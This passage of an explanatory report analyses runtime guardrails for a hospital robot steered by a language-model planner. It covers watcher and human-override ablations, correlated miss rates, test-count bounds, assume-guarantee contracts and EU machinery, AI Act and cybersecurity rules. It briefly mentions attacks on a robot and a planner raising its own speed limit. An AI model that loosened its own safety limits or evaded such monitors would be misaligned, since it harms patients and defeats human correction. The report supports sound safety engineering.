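| None | 96.2% | 61.4% | 22.1% | 92.2% |
| Admission check | 46.8% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 89.4% |
| Policy guard | 59.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 90.0% |
| Watcher | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 91.1% |
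| Recovery manager | 96.2% | 59.0% | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Human override | 77.6% | 59.2% | 24.3% | 88.9% |

Most components affect only one or two columns, so they can't replace each other. Without the watcher, no other component detected a violation in progress.

Recovery hardly changed without the watcher, which suggests that the recovery test started with failures that were already identified. A real robot has to detect a failure before it can recover. If the watcher detected these failures as often as it detected violations, only about 56% of them would end in recovery (61.3% of 91.4%).

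In a separate test, the human override blocked every risky request that lacked approval, while 34.2% went ahead when there was no override. Random numbers stood in for human approvals, so the test shows that the override blocks unapproved requests, but not that a busy nurse would make good decisions about which ones to approve.

### Where the watcher's figures come from

In the simulation, the watcher detected a violation with a probability that the researchers had set for each environment, such as 0.3 in a relaxed simulation setting and 0.5 in a test setting. The 61.3% detection rate is largely an average of those probabilities, so it doesn't measure how well software can recognise danger. Higher probabilities would have raised the rate without any improvement in the robot's sensors. They might also have caused more false alarms, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the watcher.

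Detection was worst for a person coming too close, at 24.2%. The watcher ignored people except in the setting for spaces shared with humans. Qin and colleagues say roughly a third of the tests used this setting, which implies that the watcher detected about 73% of the people it was supposed to. Elsewhere they describe four equally likely settings, which would imply about 97%. Either figure is more relevant than 24.2% to a hospital robot that always works among people, but both still depend on a number the researchers chose.

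The unsafe continuation figure of 22.2% is harder to explain, because one would expect it to match the 38.7% of violations that the watcher missed. The shares for detected violations and unsafe continuation add up to 100% in the three simpler systems but only 83.5% in every version with the watcher, leaving 16.5% of violations neither detected nor counted as unsafe.

Qin and colleagues don't explain this gap. The simulation may not have counted some violations as unsafe because they didn't matter in the current setting, such as a person near a robot that was supposed to be working alone, or entry into a permitted zone. The detection rates suggest that such cases made up roughly 15% to 16% of the total, which is close to the gap. If this is the reason, the comparison favours the full system, because the same cases counted as unsafe when there was no watcher. Without a clear definition, a cautious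 buyer should assume that 38.7% of violations continued.

The checks before each action took 0.93 microseconds on average. They compared stored labels and numbers, so this figure excludes the time a real robot needs to recognise a person or locate itself. Qin and colleagues estimate that ROS 2 would add 100 to 500 microseconds per message. That is still short compared with the hospital robot's 20 ms control cycle.

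### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Several layers that guard against the same hazard look very effective on paper. If three layers each miss 10% of hazards and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three. On the hospital robot, this could be an overbed table that passes above the beam of the only distance sensor. The shared cause accounts for 1% of all hazards, and each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own. The total is about

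0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1%, eleven times the first estimate.

A fourth layer that relied on the same sensor would lower the miss rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the failures from shared causes, perhaps with a second sensor at another height, would lower it to about 0.6%. If only one layer addresses a hazard, the robot misses that hazard as often as the layer does.

Tests can reveal shared causes of failure if the team records whether each layer catches each hazard, including hazards that another layer has already stopped. Out of 1,000 injected hazards, about one would get past every layer if the layers were independent, compared with about eleven given the shared cause above. The tests must include the shared cause, however. If the team never puts an overbed table in the corridor, the layers could look independent.

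### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose the robot stops correctly 300 times in a row when a dummy appears from a doorway. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but it can't claim a much lower limit.

A 1% miss rate could be far too high. If people step out in front of the robot 20 times a day, the robot would miss one every five days on average. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the miss rate is three divided by the number of trials run without a miss, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and below 0.01% about 30,000. RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks on a real robot, which is consistent with attackers succeeding up to about 8% of the time.

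A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, engineers need to test new scenarios as well as repeat the old ones, because the fix may work only in the case that failed.

The same rule applies to false stops. With the heartbeat timeout of 150 ms, the hospital robot is expected to make one false stop about every 14 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than that, the team would need about 42 hours of driving without a false stop.

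The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the team uses ten doorways 30 times each, and the result depends entirely on the doorway, it has only ten independent trials. Ten clean results would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 26%. Attackers look for the one situation that works, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against them.

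Some parts of the robot don't need thousands of trials. For example, an engineer can prove that a short function never approves a speed above 1.0 m/s, whatever number it receives. Testing can then focus on what the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the wheels turn at the approved speed.

### Contracts between guardrails

A layer can work as designed and still fail because another part of the robot violates one of the layer's assumptions. For example, the hospital robot's interceptor keeps 0.3 m clear of a stationary obstacle only if the distance reading is at most 12 cm too long and the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s². A contract states such assumptions alongside the guarantee that depends on them. Designers can make the input validator responsible for the 12 cm limit. Writing the contract also shows that no layer yet checks the brakes on a wet floor.

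Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of such contracts for agents based on language models. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules. The second checks that the robot is certified to work in the current conditions, and the third controls motion. Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes, and each guarantee has a probability because no layer is perfect.

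Their example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms and brings water. They assume that the three layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, so the failure rates are 5%, 10% and 8%. In the worst case, no two failures ever coincide, so at least one layer fails in 23% of cases and the robot is safe in the other 77%. This 77% is a lower bound whether or not the failures are independent.

Each layer protects against something different, so one failure is enough to make the robot unsafe. If a shared cause makes several layers fail at the same time, the robot is unsafe less often than if they failed at different times. Shared causes have the opposite effect on backup layers. If every failure of the better layers coincided with a failure of the weakest one, the robot would be safe 90% of the time.

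Strengthening one layer also can't make up for a weakness in another. In the example, if dirty sensors reduced the second layer's success to 75%, the worst case would fall to 62%. Raising the other two layers to 99% would bring it back only to 73%.

Bensalem and colleagues also calculate a more favourable figure of 85.7%, assuming that the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. All these inputs are illustrative. They also give a formula that adds back the overlaps between pairs of failures. They present the result as a lower limit, but it is an upper limit because the formula ignores cases in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example, the formula gives 83.0%, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%. The difference is small here, but a safety guarantee shouldn't rely on that formula.

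The claim that three layers are "structurally required" depends on timing. A program can check a plan before the robot senses anything, but it can't check the corridor until the sensors return data, or the motion until the robot moves. This is a convincing argument for checking at three stages, but a less convincing one for three separate components, since Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could do all three checks in sequence. They object that this would make each stage harder for outsiders to audit.

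They describe their formulas as a target for certification, and nobody can yet certify a robot with them. One obstacle is that each step of a language model's work depends on earlier steps, so statistics for independent trials don't apply. The team would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever the model changed. The written assumptions are already useful for the hospital robot, even without reliable probabilities.

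### The EU Machinery Regulation

The hospital robot would almost certainly count as machinery under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, it replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. In December 2026, manufacturers are therefore still selling robots under the old directive.

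Point 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III covers accidental or deliberate corruption of software, data or the hardware that gives access to them. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer has to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately. The robot must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

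Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand faults, ordinary human error and reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A planner would break this rule if it raised the hospital robot's speed limit to finish deliveries sooner, but probably not if it lowered the limit.

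The same point requires the robot to log interventions and the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and to keep this log for five years after each upload. If the robot has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy, it must also record data on its safety software's decisions and keep that data for one year. Such a robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

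The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning on the ward clearly fits the phrase, but a planner whose model stays fixed between updates is harder to classify. A cautious manufacturer would keep the decision records anyway. The hospital robot's full log would fill about 800 GB in a year, but the duty covers only decisions by safety software, so a smaller record may be enough.

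Annex III also allows maintenance with a protective device switched off. The mode selector must then disable all other modes, permit hazardous movement only while someone holds a control and only under reduced risk, and prevent anything the machine's sensors detect from triggering such movement. A maintenance mode that requires a held button and limits speed to 0.1 m/s meets most of these conditions.

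### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these and other duties for high-risk systems because the supporting standards were late.

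It also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the act's duties will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
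| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

Until the new requirements apply, the relevant duties for the hospital robot are the logging duties in the previous section. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, points out that the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements apply even though it has no harmonised standards for AI yet.

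The 2026 changes also clarify which AI counts as a safety component. A language model that checks plans for injury risks would count, because its purpose is to prevent harm. AI used only for convenience doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. A delivery planner might or might not count, depending on how much harm its failure could cause.

### The standards

Manufacturers usually show that they meet such broad requirements by following a more detailed standard. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) is the draft of one such standard, EN 50742, which covers protection against corruption. CENELEC, which develops European electrical standards, closed its enquiry on the draft on 27 February 2026, and the final text may differ.

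The draft has four security levels for safety functions, from 0 for a completely isolated system to 3 for one that is highly likely to be attacked, such as one connected to the internet. At level 1, a simple checksum at start-up is enough to check the software. Level 3 requires cryptographic checks at start-up and during operation, secure boot, and messages that an attacker can't alter or replay. Manufacturers may instead follow IEC 62443, an existing series of industrial security standards.

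The draft excludes the likelihood of becoming a target from the threat assessment, because nobody can predict it. Manufacturers therefore can't choose a low level by arguing that nobody would want to attack a delivery robot, but they may consider how easily an attack could succeed.

The draft requires the machine to log changes to safety settings and safety software, keep each record for at least five years and protect the log against tampering. It doesn't require a particular method, such as a hash chain. Its logging rules don't cover events that only trigger a safe state. A log could therefore meet these rules without recording anything about why the robot braked, or failed to brake, in front of a patient, so the hospital needs the fuller log for its own investigations.

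ISO 10218:2025 is the current international standard for industrial robots and the installations they work in. The 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. It doesn't cover service robots in places open to the public, so it would not apply to the hospital robot as a whole. ISO 13482, which covers service robots, is a closer match. Qin and colleagues suggest turning both standards into rules for a runtime layer, which could give a manufacturer an initial set of rules to build on.

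### What compliance leaves open

A robot can comply with the law and still have a known weakness. Under Annex III, if current technology does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. The CE marking on the finished robot is the manufacturer's own indication that it conforms, even if an outside body has assessed it.

Points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 also set no maximum miss rate or minimum number of trials. Two manufacturers could protect their software, limit their settings and keep the required records, even if one's robot missed a person once in 100 encounters and the other's once in 10,000. The test results would show the difference, so the hospital should ask for them along with the declaration of conformity. It should also ask how many trials there were, how varied they were, and which software version the team tested.

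The regulation requires these records only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It doesn't give an injured patient's family a right to read them, which is one more reason to settle access to the log in the purchase contract.

Factory tests cannot reproduce the floors, doorways and furniture of every hospital, but Annex III helps with this problem. Where applicable, it requires that machines allow users to test the safety functions and that the manufacturer supply any special equipment and instructions needed. The hospital can then repeat the braking test in its own corridors, including on a freshly mopped floor.
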